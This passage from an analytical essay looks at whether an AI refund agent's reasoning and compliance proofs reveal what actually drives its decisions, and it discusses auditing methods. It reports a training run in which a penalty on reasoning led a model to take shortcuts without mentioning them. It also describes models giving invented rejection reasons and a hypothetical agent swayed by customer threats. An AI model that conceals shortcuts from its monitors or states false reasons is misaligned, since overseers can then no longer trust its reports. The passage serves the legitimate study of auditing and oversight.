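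Difficulty seems to matter much more than the type of error. The type could have explained the difference, since the errors were wrong numbers in the arithmetic problems and mostly misleading statements in the other tasks. But in a further test, misleading statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the school problems, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of hard arithmetic problems.

Jia and Mu tested three small models, and more tasks may be easy for larger ones. Deciding a refund that depends on a date and a defect is easy for almost any current model, so the agent's written reasoning may have little effect on its decision. In a harder case, the reasoning is more likely to affect the decision, but so is a false step that the agent has copied from a customer's email.

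### Training a model to give better-looking reasons

If a shop finds threats in its agent's reasoning and tries to train them out, the agent may stop mentioning the threats but still be influenced by them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

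*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, such words stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

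Rewarding an agent for proofs that pass the checker could have a similar effect. The agent would learn to submit valid proofs, which is what the shop wants, but the reward wouldn't make those proofs reflect how the agent actually decided. If the shop also penalised any mention of a threat, it would lose the easiest way to find out that threats work.

### Whether the motive matters if the proof is valid

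One can reply that the agent's motive doesn't matter, because the proof shows that the refund complies with the rules either way. Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee for the travel contract relies on this, since it holds even if attackers control the agent. Not having to establish the motive is a considerable advantage, because the studies above suggest that doing so is hard.

Moral philosophy's distinction between two kinds of justification partly supports this reply. Baum and colleagues call an action externally justified if the reasons that really apply favour it, and internally justified if the reasons the agent *has* favour it. An agent that knows about the defect but approves the refund because of the threat can meet both conditions, since neither requires the agent to have acted for the reason that justifies the action.

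The reply fails for rules about motives, which are common in anti-discrimination law. If the shop may not refuse a refund because of a customer's religion, whether a refusal complies depends on what caused it. A proof of compliance would need the premise "religion did not affect this decision", and no order record contains that fact. An agent could assert the premise, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that assertion.

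People who think motives matter can also point to discretionary choices. In the two-group example, the proofs are valid but the treatment is unfair, because the rules left the choice to the agent and the agent based it on something other than the merits of the case. This argument doesn't apply when the rules require a single action, as they would if the shop owed every eligible customer a refund.

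The shop could instead regulate the result by requiring that approval rates for the two groups differ by at most five percentage points. A program can check this from the log without information about motives. But the agent could comply by refusing 30 more customers in the first group, which would make the rates equal without helping anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the shop cared about the gap.

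Motives also matter in cases that the rules don't cover properly, like the unsafe file operations that got past Koomullil's checked runtime. The agent's own tendencies are then the only protection left. An agent that approves refunds because products are defective would probably cause less trouble in these cases than one that responds to threats. But even an agent that follows the returns policy faithfully may have no sensible tendency when someone asks to exchange a gift. Motives matter less here if the shop refuses every case outside the rules.

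The remaining argument is about prediction. Suppose the agent approves 90% of eligible customers who threaten a bad review and 60% of those who don't. If one in ten makes a threat, it approves 630 of every 1,000 eligible requests. If word spreads and half of them make threats, it approves 750. At 40 euros each, the 120 extra refunds cost 4,800 euros. Every refund has a valid proof, so the shop could not have predicted the increase from the proofs alone.

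This is a good reason to want to know what drives the decisions, but the shop only needs to know that threats raise the approval rate from 60% to 90%. It can measure that from outside, without knowing the agent's motives in any deep sense. Karvonen and colleagues similarly judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when the prompt changes.

### Letting the reasons set the options

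One remedy is to apply the rules before the agent chooses. Baum and colleagues' design and its successor, GRACE, do this by filtering the agent's options by explicit reasons. The reasons then affect which actions are permitted. If the fact that someone is drowning is removed from the input, the set of permitted actions changes, so the reason for the restriction can't have been added after the choice.

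The restriction only partly determines the decision. The rules allow the agent to either grant or refuse a refund to each of the 200 customers, so it could still approve refunds for 90 customers in one group and 60 in the other.

Bias can also enter earlier, when a language model decides which facts go into the rules. If the same model reads the threat and fills in whether the software is defective, it may be more likely to enter "defective" when the customer sounds dangerous. The rules would then run before the choice, as intended, but the threat would still have produced the refund. Young mentions an earlier method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a program and computes the answer from it. This guarantees that the program produced the answer, but the model's translation may still have been biased toward a particular answer.

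The shop can reduce this risk by controlling what information each part of the system receives. The component that assesses the defect gets the photo and the technician's notes, but not the customer's email or name. Information withheld from the component can't affect its assessment, although the photo may still show something about the customer's home.

When an agent has to follow a checklist that it wrote itself, testers can check whether it does by editing the checklist. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes two tests for such intermediate steps. Testers either correct a checklist that was wrong or alter a correct one so that it implies a different decision. In both cases, a model that relies on its checklist should change its decision to match. A shop can make these tests unnecessary by having ordinary code compute the decision from the completed checklist, provided that the checklist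 leaves nothing to discretion.

### Requiring reasons for refusals

The shop could also require a checkable reason whenever the agent refuses a refund. The rules don't forbid refunds for the 50 eligible customers who got nothing, so the agent would have to cite a ground that the shop accepts for discretionary refusals, such as three or more returns in the past year, and the checker could look this up.

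Checking stated reasons against the facts of the case would stop invented grounds, which are common. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked language models to choose among several candidates from short profiles, and to name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the profile. A checker with access to the same profile would have caught these errors.

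It wouldn't catch selective use of a true ground. Suppose 40 customers in each group have returned three or more items, and the agent refuses refunds to all 40 in the second group but only 10 in the first. The totals are still 90 and 60 approvals, but now all 50 refusals carry valid reasons. To find the problem, the auditor has to look for customers who got a refund despite the ground that the agent used against others. There are 30 of them, all in the first group. The shop could make the ground binding for everyone, but that would remove the discretion it wanted the agent to have.

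Rastogi also tested whether a model rejected an option because of the missing fact it complained about. In one example, a model rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place didn't change the model's decision.

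Results over many questions were mixed. In one of three sets of tests, with 387 items, adding the missing fact changed the choice clearly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence. Among items where only one of the two changed the choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The other two sets showed no reliable difference between them when they were added to the rejected candidate's profile. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned, an effect unrelated to the content of the complaint.

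The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), so a current commercial agent may do better. Still, if an agent refuses two customers for lack of a receipt, one might send the receipt and get the money only because the agent looked at the case again, while the other might send it and get a new objection.

### Auditing by intervention

The proofs don't show what causes the agent's decisions, but the shop can test this directly. It could rerun all 200 requests on a copy of the agent, changing only the customer's group. If group membership is the cause, approvals should fall to about 60 for requests originally from the first group and rise to about 90 for those from the second. If approvals hardly change, the cause is probably something correlated with group membership, such as how formally customers write. Arcuschin and colleagues found that formality of writing was one of the attributes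 that influenced decisions without appearing in the reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully auditing one behaviour in this way at $1 to $2, and cheaper models could do it for less than a tenth of that. Arcuschin and colleagues also automated the search for attributes worth testing, by having a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest what might matter.

That list is also a weak point, because an audit tests only what a person or model has thought of. If no sample email contains a threat, the audit may never test one. Edits can also change more than the tester intended, as when a new first name suggests a different age as well as a different sex. Arcuschin and colleagues use another language model to remove such cases, but some odd combinations remain. They also drop any attribute that the audited model mentions in more than 30% of the cases where that attribute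 changed the decision, so an influence mentioned a third of the time wouldn't count as hidden.

Even a thorough audit can show only that religion shifts approvals by 3.7 points on average, not whether it decided a particular person's application. If that person appeals, the shop can rerun the request many times with and without the attribute, which gives a probability for the current agent and wording. If the shop has replaced the model since the refusal, it needs the old version to run the test. To answer such appeals, the shop therefore has to keep the exact input and agent version for its refusals as well as its approvals.
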